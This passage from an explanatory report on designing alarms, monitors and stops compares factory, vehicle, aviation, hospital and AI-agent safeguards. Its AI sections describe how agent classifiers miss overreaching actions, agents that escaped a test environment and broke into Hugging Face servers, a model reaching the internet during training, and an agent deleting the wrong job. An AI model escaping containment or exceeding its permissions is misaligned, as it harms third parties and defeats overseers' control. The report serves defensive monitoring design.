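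| | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The careful check removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through about 11% of the real overreaching actions that the filter had caught. If one action in 1,000 were dangerous, the share of blocks that were correct would rise from about 1% to 17%. The miss rate was also 17%, but it was measured on only 52 real cases, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

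A second stage of this kind can clear an alarm but can't catch a hazard that the first stage missed. The designer should therefore set the first stage to flag too much, as Anthropic did. Even then, the second stage's slow reasoning runs on only about one in twelve harmless actions that reach the classifier.

The two stages use the same model and nearly the same input, with only the final instruction differing, so they are far from independent. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user's request to "clean up" some proposed code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions, but every change did more harm than good. Asking the user directly would provide better evidence of consent but would add another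 prompt.

The classifier never receives the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It doesn't receive the results of the agent's commands either, and a separate check scans those for planted instructions. An attacker who hides instructions in a web page would have to get past both the classifier and this check, which examine different evidence.

### The price of waiting: Uber's test car

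A moving car can't wait for a second check the way an agent can. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, Uber's software held back hard braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms. According to the NTSB report, this delay began whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² (about 0.7 g) or braking that built up very abruptly. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The human operator could take over, but got no alert when the delay began. If the hazard was still there afterwards, the car braked hard if this could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

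| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" |
| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and begins the one-second delay at 43 mph |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, and the software sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |
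| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

A rough calculation from these speeds suggests that the car would have hit her at about 17 mph if it had braked at 7 m/s² from the moment it predicted the collision. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. Within that limit, the impact speed would have been about 35 mph, so removing the delay alone would have helped only a little.

The earlier seconds mattered more, when the car's sensors had detected something but the software had not yet predicted a collision. This lasted more than four seconds. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it couldn't work out that the woman was crossing the road. The sensors detected an object throughout, and only its classification was inconsistent. A designer who requires agreement over time should apply that requirement to the fact that matters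 for the stop, such as "something is moving into our path", and not to the exact label.

Uber had also disabled the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking system, which could have acted independently. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors, but tests by outside organisations also suggested that the system could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

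Unnecessary hard braking can also be dangerous. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the cars were driving themselves, though the NTSB doesn't say how many of these collisions followed a false alarm. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It criticized Uber for combining the delay with a rule against braking when it would only make a crash less severe, and for relying on an operator who was watching a video on a phone.

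After the crash, Uber removed the delay and made Volvo's braking work alongside its own system. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result may not apply at the original speeds.

### The price of a single sensor: the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down because one sensor gave a false reading. The sensor measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, which is high when an aircraft is close to stalling. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one.

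The *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX*, by the US aviation regulator, describes how a single false reading led to repeated interventions. The MCAS software reset when the pilots countered it with a switch, and it pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch. Each push added to the last until the pilots could no longer compensate with the control column alone. On the first aircraft that crashed, the false reading came from a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated.

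Boeing's redesign requires agreement and also limits the harm that a false activation can do:

- MCAS ignores the sensors if their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees.
- It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes high.
- It can't move the tail so far that the pilots lose control of the aircraft's pitch.
- The cockpit display shows a warning when the sensors disagree. On earlier aircraft, this warning worked only if the airline had bought an optional display.

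If two sensors disagree, the system can't tell which one is wrong. The redesigned MCAS then does nothing, which is sensible because an aircraft rarely needs MCAS and a false activation can be deadly. PolicyRisk's *FAA Still Making Boeing 737 MAX Jump Through Safety Hoops* summarises a later US requirement for new aircraft to have a "synthetic" angle-of-attack system. An estimate calculated from other instruments could help identify the faulty sensor.

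### When one source is enough

Uber's car needed to act quickly on imperfect evidence, while MCAS needed a second reading before it acted at all. The severity of the harm can't explain the difference, since people died in both cases. The important difference is what a mistaken intervention could do. A hard stop on one source is justified when all four of these conditions hold:

1. The hazard is critical on the four-level severity scale.
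2. A second source would respond too late, or would miss too many of the hazards that the first one catches.
3. The stop leads quickly to a safe state, and people can release it easily if it is false.
4. The false stops from that one source are few enough for people to investigate.

MCAS fails the third condition because pushing the nose down is itself dangerous. A command to delete a live database fails the second, since the agent can wait a few seconds for another check. A hand near the packaging line's moving parts meets the first and third, and also the second if no other sensor is fast enough. At the loose setting, though, the camera fails the fourth because it triggers about 21 stops a week and the supervisor has time to investigate only six.

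A designer with two fast sensors can let either one stop the line when its evidence is strong and require both when it is weak. Suppose the packaging line stops if either sensor reaches the strict threshold or both reach the loose one. If the sensors' errors were independent, this rule would catch 98% of hazards with about 4.3 false stops a week, while one camera at its middle setting catches 90% with five false stops. If the sensors shared 10% of their false alarms, the rule would cause about 5.9 false stops a week, slightly more than the supervisor could investigate.

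The team also has to decide how the system counts a broken sensor. If it counts as a "no", the line has no protection until somebody notices. If it counts as a "yes", the other sensor can stop the line alone, and false stops return to about 20 a week. For a hazard that meets the first three conditions, "yes" is safer for a short time, as long as the screen shows packers why the line is stopping more often and somebody repairs the sensor before packers start to bypass it.

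## Arranging the steps between a warning and a stop

A single threshold divides situations into those the monitor ignores and those it stops. A designer can make better use of the same probabilities by adding cheaper responses in between. From mildest to strongest, they are:

1. Log: record the case, and look at it only if something else goes wrong.
2. Review later: have someone check it within a day or a week.
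3. Warn: tell someone now, but let the activity continue.
4. Slow or restrict: run the line at a lower speed, or take away an AI agent's permission to change files.
5. Pause for confirmation: halt until the person at hand has looked and decided. This is a soft stop.
6. Stop: use a hard stop, which the person at hand can't simply dismiss.

### The decision table

The table combines the probability of danger with the four severity levels.

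| Probability of danger | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | Log | Log | Log | Log |
| 0.1% to 1% | Log | Log | Review later | Slow or restrict |
| 1% to 10% | Log | Review later | Warn | Pause |
| 10% to 50% | Log | Warn | Slow or restrict | Stop |
| Above 50% | Review later | Warn | Pause | Stop |

If a second, independent source agrees, the team moves the case up one response, for example from "pause" to "stop". It shouldn't do this if the probability already includes the second source, because that would count the source twice. If the team has measured the second source's error rates, it should instead recalculate the probability and use the matching row. For example, a second sensor with the same error rates as the camera at its loose setting would raise a 0.33% chance of danger to about 14%, if the two erred independently.

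The boundaries come from the cost rule, applied to one step at a time. A stronger response is worthwhile when:

p > extra cost ÷ (extra cost + extra loss prevented)

Suppose slowing the packaging line for a false alarm costs €10, and slowing it for a real hazard halves the expected loss of €50,000. Slowing is then worthwhile when the probability of a real hazard is above 0.04%. Halting costs another €90 and prevents the remaining €25,000 loss, so it is worthwhile above 0.36%. The table uses higher boundaries, 0.1% and 1%, because false alarms also make later alarms less credible.

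| Camera score | Chance of danger | Response for a hand | Times a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 29% | Stop | 2.8 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 3.2% | Pause | 3.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.33% | Slow | 15 |
| Below 0.4 | 0.005% | Log | 979 |

The line halts about six times a week, as it would at the camera's middle setting, but the supervisor has to release it only about three times. Packers can clear the pauses themselves after looking at the camera's image. The slowdowns give some protection in situations that the middle setting ignores. Packers may come to resent 15 slowdowns a week too, so the team should count how often packers switch the camera off.

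### Three cases

In the first case, the possible harm is grave but confidence is low. The camera gives a shape near the moving parts a score of 0.5, which means a 0.33% chance that a hand is in danger. The hazard is critical, so the line slows. If a light curtain also detects something, the line pauses.

In the second case, a monitor estimates a 5% chance that an AI agent's next command would delete a live database that has no tested backup. This is also critical, so the agent pauses and asks the user whether to continue. About 19 out of 20 such pauses would be unnecessary, but a deletion is rarely urgent, so the delay usually does little harm. If a separate check finds that the agent's access token belongs to the live system, the response becomes a stop.

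The third case is minor harm at high confidence. The camera assigns a 95% probability to its lens being slightly dirty, and someone should clean it by the next working day. The dirty lens is almost 300 times as likely as the endangered hand, so a rule based on confidence alone would stop the line for the lens but not for the hand.

The designer has to adapt the table when a response can't take effect in time, and should replace that response with a stronger one. This is why the critical column has no warnings. The designer also has to adapt the table where stopping is itself dangerous, as it can be when software blocks a drug order. The strongest response there may have to be a pause that the doctor can end within minutes.

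### How often to ask a person

If a user checks an agent's work only at the end, an early mistake may spoil everything that follows. Checking every step avoids this but can take longer than doing the task by hand. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat the timing of checks as a scheduling problem in *When Should Users Check?*, a paper for the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. When something went wrong, people usually confirmed the error, diagnosed it from the history, corrected it and had the agent redo the later steps. Their model estimates how long this sequence takes and places the checks to minimize the total task time.

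In a test with 48 participants, checks placed this way cut the time per task by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 participants preferred them. The study did not compare them with checks after every step.

A simpler calculation, which leaves out the time for diagnosis and correction, shows how the trade-off works. An error falls, on average, halfway between two checks, so the agent has to redo about half of the steps in that interval. The best number of steps between checks is then roughly:

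n = √(2 × time per check ÷ (chance of error per step × time per step))

If a check takes 30 seconds, a step takes 20 seconds, and 2% of steps go wrong, the user should check about every 12 steps. If only 0.5% go wrong, the interval doubles to about 24 steps.

Both calculations minimise time, so they suit mistakes that the agent can fix by redoing the work. They also assume that a check finds the mistake, which is doubtful because people's catch rates are low. For a critical action, the check should come immediately before the action, regardless of the schedule.

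### How long to wait for an answer

A time limit has to give a person enough time to decide but expire before the hazard causes harm. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the median decision took 33 to 39 seconds with the two fullest displays, so a 30-second limit would have cut off more than half of those decisions. Those participants were already looking at the screen, and a user who is working in another window or has gone to lunch needs much longer.

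When the hazard allows less time than that, the system must act first and check with a person afterwards, as the packaging line does when it stops on detecting a possible hand and then shows the packer the image.

The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Going ahead without an answer has an expected loss of p × L, while continuing to wait has whatever loss the delay causes. The software should refuse the database deletion, because if silence counted as approval, the prompt would give no protection while the user was away. But a blocked drug order leaves a patient untreated, so after a few minutes without an answer the software should send the question to a second pharmacist or doctor.

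Refusing by default can also damage credibility. If a user comes back after an hour and finds that the agent has been waiting since the second minute, they will probably look for a way to turn the prompts off. The agent should therefore carry on with any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

### What to show the person

Hossain and colleagues' paper, from November 2026, argues that an approval screen should state the consequence of an action. They designed their fullest display around four rules:

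- Repeat the user's original restriction word for word.
- Show the exact tool, file and recipient, as the monitor recorded them and not as the agent describes them. If any of these change after the approval, check again.
- State the combined effect of this action and the relevant earlier ones. For the file meant for an auditor, the screen names the records that went into it.
- Link each statement to the recorded events behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

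The screen leaves the person to judge whether the action breaks the user's rule. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people using this screen approved 7 of 30 harmful requests, the same number as with a plain log of events. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

The statement of the consequence also has to be correct. In a separate test without participants, the monitor behind the display detected 89% of 120 violations. For the other 11%, a reviewer would have had no accurate statement of the consequence.

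### When a person adds nothing

The same monitor, used as an automatic gate, cut the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out from 43.3% to 5.0%. The gate blocked actions when it found a violation or lacked the evidence to decide. In the user study, people with the best display still approved 24% of the harmful requests. The two tests differed too much to compare directly, but they give little reason to think that having people review each block with the same evidence would improve on the gate.

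A person adds more when they have information that the monitor lacks. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computer cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. A monitor can detect that the user never named that job, but only the user knows which one they meant.

Asking a person for confirmation is pointless if they can't answer in time or have no real power to refuse. In those cases, the designer should choose between an automatic stop and no stop, rather than add a prompt just to have someone to blame.

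### Three blocks in a row or twenty in total

Unlike a packaging line, Anthropic's programming agent can try another way, so the software calls the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Until then, the software tells the agent why it blocked each action and instructs it to find a safer path without working around the block. If the agent reaches either limit with no user to ask, the process ends.

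A single false positive therefore causes one retry and takes none of the user's time. C in the cost rule is then smaller, because it covers a little computing instead of an interruption to a person, so the threshold can be lower.

If errors were independent, then at the measured false-positive rate of 0.4%, three false blocks in a row would halt only about one in 31,000 tasks of 500 actions each. Twenty false blocks would take an average of 5,000 actions to accumulate. But the errors are probably not independent, because an agent's second attempt often resembles its first. If the classifier also blocked half of all retries after a false block, one in four false blocks would lead to three in a row.

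Retries also give a dangerous action more chances to get through. The classifier misses 17% of overreaching actions, so an agent that made three independent attempts would get at least one past it 43% of the time (1 − 0.83³). The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that catches the first attempt will often catch the next. A designer could still halt the agent at the first block when the harm is critical.

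Anthropic also uses milder responses. The agent can read files without a check, and it can edit files inside the project because the user can review and undo those changes. The software adds a warning to what the agent reads if a web page seems to contain planted instructions, or if a helper agent returns results after suspicious behaviour.

A packaging team could also count repeated stops. If the same reflection stops the line three times in a shift, the system could call maintenance, so that packers don't get used to pressing restart.

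### Graded review at OpenAI

OpenAI has mostly reviewed its internal coding agents after they act, and it grades the alerts by severity. In March 2026, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company reported on five months of monitoring covering tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, which went to the company's safety and security teams. Many came from employees testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own plan.

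That is about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to investigate. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, but this is a weak test because employees report only what they notice.

The empty top level also provides no information about activity that nobody monitored. In July 2026, agents running an OpenAI research model escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, says OpenAI had not switched on its misbehaviour monitors for those tests.

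OpenAI described an expanded system on 29 October 2026. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI describe four layers, each more expensive than the one before.

| Layer | What examines the activity | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Small classifiers that read patterns inside the model | Flags too much on purpose; a random 5% of unflagged activity also goes on to layer 1 |
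| 1 | An AI reviewer | Reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools |
| 2 | An AI investigator | Reconstructs events from the full history and can run code in isolation |
| 3 | A further automated investigation, for sensitive work | Compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person |

Internal coding sessions and the most advanced training runs skip layer 0 and go straight to the AI reviewer, which checks them at the end of each turn. The company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes.

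In September, a model in training reached the internet through a misconfigured network service. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. According to Diario TI, OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models while it strengthened their containment. The company also replayed the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This test favours the system, because OpenAI had expanded it in response to that incident.

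An alert after 15 minutes would have come too late to stop the agent that deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. This kind of review suits harm that takes hours to develop and has other barriers in its way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents monitoring as one of several layers of protection, alongside isolated environments and training without live internet access. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company's September guidelines say that a priority alert should call an on-call person and automatically pause the training run before anyone has reviewed the alert. Pausing a training run by mistake mostly just delays it.

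### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police officers pointed guns at students outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, and handcuffed a 16-year-old who had been holding a bag of chips. Omnilert, an AI system that searches the schools' camera images for guns, had raised an alert, but reviewers had already cancelled it. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times of these events.

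| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues the alert |
| 7:05 to 7:06 p.m. | Two school safety managers and a police facilitator review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

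The reviewers made the right decision in about two minutes, but the decision didn't reach everyone who could act on the alert. The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found* summarises an investigation by Maryland's inspector general for education. Fifteen people received the alert, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened the link in a text message and enlarged the image. The investigators noted that someone doing this on a phone could overlook the later text cancelling the alert. The principal noticed the cancellation only after speaking to police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

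Fewer than 1% of the thousands of Omnilert alerts since 2023 had required a call to the police. Human review was therefore essential, and anyone who bypassed it was likely to send officers to a false alarm.

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, use the Omnilert app instead of text messages, and train staff and police twice a year. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports the finding that the school system loses control over alert notifications once police are involved.

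Students sued the school system, the police and Omnilert in November 2026. According to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students allege that the principal overrode the cancellation and that the officers had the image but did not review it before drawing their guns. Their lawyer asks whether the principal had the authority to override the cancellation. Omnilert replied that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

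### Who may cancel, who is told and who may restart

Omnilert's rule is too simple if it means nobody may question a cancellation. A principal who can see a gun should call the police whatever the reviewers decided. But a person with no new evidence should have to speak to the reviewers first, and anyone who calls the police should tell them that the reviewers cancelled the alert. The system can help by showing the cancellation where the original image was, so that nobody can open the image without seeing that the alert was cancelled.

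Most of the staff who received the Kenwood alert got it for awareness only. A designer could hold such copies back until the review is over, a delay of two minutes in this case. But if the gun were real, a principal might need those minutes to lock the doors. A compromise is to label the first message "under review" and tell each recipient what they should and should not do.

The authority to restart should go to someone who can see whether the danger has passed and who will not suffer for taking the time to check. British railways give this authority to the signaller, not the driver.

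| | Packaging line | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who may end a pause | The packer, after looking at the image | The user who set the task |
| Who is told at once | The packer and the shift supervisor | The user |
| Who is told later | The team that maintains the camera | The security team |
| Who may restart after a stop | The supervisor, or a named deputy on every shift | The person responsible for the system at risk |
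| Who may never restart | Anyone who can't see the machine | The agent, or another agent acting for it |

The deputy matters because, if the only supervisor is in a meeting, the line stays halted and packers have a good reason to find another way to start it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require some of these controls for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or in medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing such a system must be able to override its output and to interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

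The article requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The requirement doesn't apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

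The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

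Article 14 doesn't apply directly to the packaging camera, because the amendment moved machinery to a different part of Annex I. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these are due to apply by 2 August 2028.

Stopping an AI system that is itself a monitor removes the protection it provides. If someone stops the packaging camera and the line keeps running, they have in effect bypassed the safeguard. Stopping the camera should therefore also stop the line, or slow it enough that a packer has time to pull a hand clear.

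## Testing the stop before launch and checking it in service

Many of the packaging camera's figures come from another factory or from guesses about how packers will behave. The team can replace some of them with its own measurements before it lets the camera stop the line. The team has to keep measuring after launch, because lighting, products and habits change.

### Four tests before launch

| Test | What it can measure | What it can't |
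|---|---|---|
| Silent running: the camera judges live scenes with its warnings and stops disconnected | False stops a week, and when they cluster | How people respond |
| Replay: the team runs recordings of past incidents through the camera | Whether and how early it would have caught them | Kinds of accident that haven't happened yet |
| Staged hazards: someone moves a dummy hand towards the moving parts | Sensitivity, and how long the line takes to stop | The base rate |
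| Drills: packers and supervisors respond to a planned stop | Whether they know what to do, and how long it takes | Whether they will still do it after fifty false stops |

Silent running should come first because it disturbs nobody. The review *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends locking the model during this stage so that the results apply to the version that will go live. The results also show how often data arrive late or not at all.

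While the camera runs silently, logging stops without making them, it protects nobody, so the existing guards have to stay in place. With an AI agent, silent running can also undercount false blocks, because the agent carries on after a block that is only logged. A real block would make it try again, and the monitor might block the second attempt too.

Replay usually covers very few incidents. If the factory has recordings of five past incidents and the camera detects all five, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 55%. Replay also requires recordings that nobody used to build or tune the camera.

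Each shift should have its own drill, with a false stop as well as a dummy hand, because the night shift may have a deputy who has never released the line. People usually take more care when they know someone is watching, so a drill probably makes their performance look better than it normally is.

For AI agents in hospital laboratories, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot after silent running and tests with users. During the pilot, people approve the agent's actions and have a tested fallback. A packaging team could start with one line. But a four-week pilot at the strict setting would give the packers only about 11 stops, and participants in Manzey's laboratory began ignoring alarms after about 40. The pilot should last months if the team wants to see habits form.

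### Silent trials of hospital AI

Hospitals have published several silent trials, and in one of them the model failed completely. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which would need surgery. On images held back from the original data, its AUROC was 0.90. From August to December 2020, a research team recorded its predictions for new patients without showing them to the doctors. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged all 523 kidneys, although 387 of them didn't need surgery.

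The researchers first suspected the mix of patients, who were younger than before and more often affected on the right side. Giving the model each patient's age and affected side raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The image file format caused most of the poor performance. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and saving the new ones as JPEGs raised the AUROC to about 0.85.

After retraining, the model reached an AUROC of 0.91 in a second silent trial with 711 kidneys and caught 97% of those that needed surgery. It still wrongly flagged 46% of the others, which a team looking only at the AUROC would have missed. The researchers had aimed for 90% sensitivity, so a higher cut-off might have removed some of those false alarms.

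Other silent trials found less dramatic problems. *P-WIN deployment* reports a 90-day trial of a model that predicted critical deterioration in a children's intensive care unit. Only 4% of its alerts were true, though this was better than the warning tool the researchers compared it with. Requests for patient data also sometimes failed, which a test on stored records would not have revealed. The trial couldn't show how nurses would react to 24 false alerts for every true one.

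*An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month silent run on 884 clinical notes. The system did somewhat worse than it had on older notes, which the researchers attribute to changes in how staff wrote notes and in the mix of patients. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run on 1,052 admissions, with results totalled each month. Monthly totals are worth copying because a six-month average can hide a monitor that is steadily getting worse.

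A team should decide before a silent run which results would delay the launch. The July 2026 review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports that hospitals have no formal guidance for this and that their methods vary. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, a British hospital team used silent-run results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety case.

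### How many cases a test needs

A short test with no errors proves less than people tend to think. If the camera's false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false stop in n harmless situations is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when n × p is about 3, which gives a simple rule:

95% upper bound on the false-positive rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show that the rate is below 0.2%, the team needs 3 ÷ 0.002, or 1,500, harmless situations without a false stop. The same reasoning applies to sensitivity. A camera that catches only 95% of hazards would catch 59 out of 59 less than 5% of the time (0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%).

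| What the team wants to show | Result it needs | Time on live data alone |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate below 0.2% | No false stop in 1,500 harmless situations | A week and a half |
| Sensitivity above 80% | 14 hazards caught out of 14, or 21 out of 22 | 14 to 22 weeks |
| Sensitivity above 95% | 59 hazards caught out of 59, or 92 out of 93 | 59 to 93 weeks |

If one real hazard occurs each week, the team would need more than a year of live data to show 95% sensitivity, but it can stage the 59 hazards needed for the test in a day or two.

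A good camera can fail these tests. One that catches 95% of hazards has only a 49% chance of catching 14 out of 14. The team should plan for more staged hazards and allow a miss or two, but fix both numbers before testing starts. If the team keeps adding trials until the camera passes, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

The strict setting would almost certainly fail a test that requires a false-stop rate below 0.2%, because its rate is 0.2%. The team would do better to check whether the supervisor can handle the stops. Suppose the camera runs silently for four weeks and would have caused eight false stops in about 4,000 situations. The upper bound on the false-stop rate is then about 0.36%, or 3.6 false stops a week. Even with the true stops added, the total is within the supervisor's limit of six.

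All these figures hold only if the cases are independent. Passing the same dummy hand under the same lamp 59 times is closer to one test than to 59, so the team should vary the glove, sleeve, angle, speed and light. Silent running has the same weakness, since four weeks in July provide little evidence of how the system handles low winter sun.

### The Washington Metro collision

On the Washington Metro, engineers knew exactly where to test for a dangerous fault, but the technicians doing the tests did not. On 22 June 2009, a train hit the back of a stopped train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) traces the accident to a single faulty track circuit.

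The Metro had about 3,000 of these circuits. Each sends an electrical signal through a section of rail, and a train's wheels divert it. If the signal doesn't reach the far end, the system treats the section as occupied and keeps other trains away. On 17 June technicians replaced part of one circuit and turned up its transmitter. A stray signal that bypassed the rails was now strong enough to register as empty track.

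For five days the circuit detected almost none of the trains that passed through its section. Most of them continued into the next section, where the system detected them again. On 22 June a slow train stopped with its whole length inside the faulty section, and the system sent the train behind it a command to accelerate to 55 mph.

People had several chances to find the fault.

| Chance | Why it failed |
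|---|---|
| Staged-train test, in which a technician bridges the rails as a train's wheels would | The circuit passed near one end but failed in the middle. A 2005 bulletin required a test in the middle, but none of the staff interviewed knew of it |
| Maintenance visit on 18 June | The crew saw the circuit give false readings but didn't report it, because the problem seemed to clear |
| Reports from train operators | Nearly every train briefly lost its speed commands there, but such losses were common |
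| Control-room alarms | They came among about 8,000 track-circuit alarms a week and cancelled themselves |
| Software that searched past data for missed trains | Engineers had recommended running it monthly. Some managers said that staff did so, but the Metro's communications superintendent found no records of it |

Metro engineers had issued the bulletin and written the software after two near-collisions with a similar cause in 2005. Data going back to 1988 showed that the circuit involved in those near-collisions had intermittently failed to detect trains all along.

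Of the 8,000 weekly alarms, about 5,000 were for sections that wrongly appeared occupied and 3,000 were for sections that wrongly appeared empty. About 100 circuits caused most of both kinds. The Metro had classed these alarms as minor because there were so many, and the computer deleted any that nobody acknowledged within 60 seconds. The NTSB concluded that the volume would have "thoroughly desensitized" the controllers.

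That conclusion is an inference, since nobody had measured the controllers' responses. It was also unclear how they should respond to such an alarm, and their screens weren't designed to warn of collisions. Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the crash, but repairing or replacing the worst 100 circuits would have removed most of the noise, and a clear instruction could have made the remaining alarms useful.

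After the collision, the Metro ran the search software twice a day and had an engineer review the results. It also began work on a version with fewer false alarms and considered giving that version a hard stop, which would cut the speed commands to trains near a faulty circuit.

### What to measure in service

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* found many calls for hospitals to monitor and retire their AI models, but little direct evidence of how they do it. The measures below are therefore a reasonable but untested starting point. Most need a baseline from the first weeks after launch.

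| Measure | How to get it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive value | Review each stop | Four or fewer real stops in the last 30, at the strict setting |
| Response time | Time from the stop until someone opens the image or checks the machine | The slowest quarter of responses gets slower, even if the median doesn't |
| Appropriate overrides | Pauses that packers cleared with no hazard present | The number rises, which means more needless pauses |
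| Inappropriate overrides | Pauses that packers cleared with a hazard present | Any at all |
| Bypass time | Log of hours switched off, plus spot checks | It rises after a run of false stops, or is concentrated in one shift or task |
| Restarts without inspection | Restarts before anyone opened the image or checked the machine | The share is higher than in the first weeks |

For an AI agent, bypass time should include sessions with blanket allow-rules, which leave no overrides in the log.

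Many organisations track only the override rate, which can be the same for careful and careless people. Suppose the camera pauses the line 100 times and three of the pauses are for a real hand. Packers who check every image clear the 97 false pauses and act on the three real ones. Packers who clear 97 pauses at random, without looking, have the same 97% override rate but clear an average of 2.9 of the three real ones. Someone has to judge which overrides were appropriate, and Ray and colleagues found that few reviews of hospital alerts report such judgements.

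Response time can mislead too. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026), 20 junior doctors in Australia described how they dealt with alerts. Some said they clicked through alerts automatically, but some of the alerts they dismissed quickly had still been useful because they prompted a moment's thought. Newton and colleagues recommend asking people about their experience as well as measuring their behaviour.

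A monitor can have a high predictive value and still miss most of the events it is meant to catch. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports a live hospital test with 2,625 patients, 86 of whom deteriorated. The model's most urgent alert was correct 60% of the time but caught 14% of the deteriorations. A standard score based on vital signs caught 38% at its lowest tested cut-off, with 16% of its alerts correct. A team that looked only at predictive value would choose the model without noticing how many deteriorations it missed.

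Counting each kind of alert separately also helps. Xie, Liu and He (2026) argue in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* that software alerts and bedside monitor alarms need separate measures because people respond to them differently. On the packaging line, a combined count of slowdowns, pauses and hard stops would hide about three hard stops a week among 18 milder events.

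### Detecting drift

Model drift is a decline in an AI monitor's accuracy as the situations it checks change. On the packaging line, new lamps or gloves of a different colour could cause it.

A rise in false stops is the easiest sign to see. At the strict setting, the team should expect about eight false stops every four weeks. If nothing has changed, a four-week period will have 14 or more only about 3% of the time, so a team that checks every four weeks would get a false signal roughly once every two years. A change in predictive value takes longer to detect, because collecting 30 stops takes almost 11 weeks.

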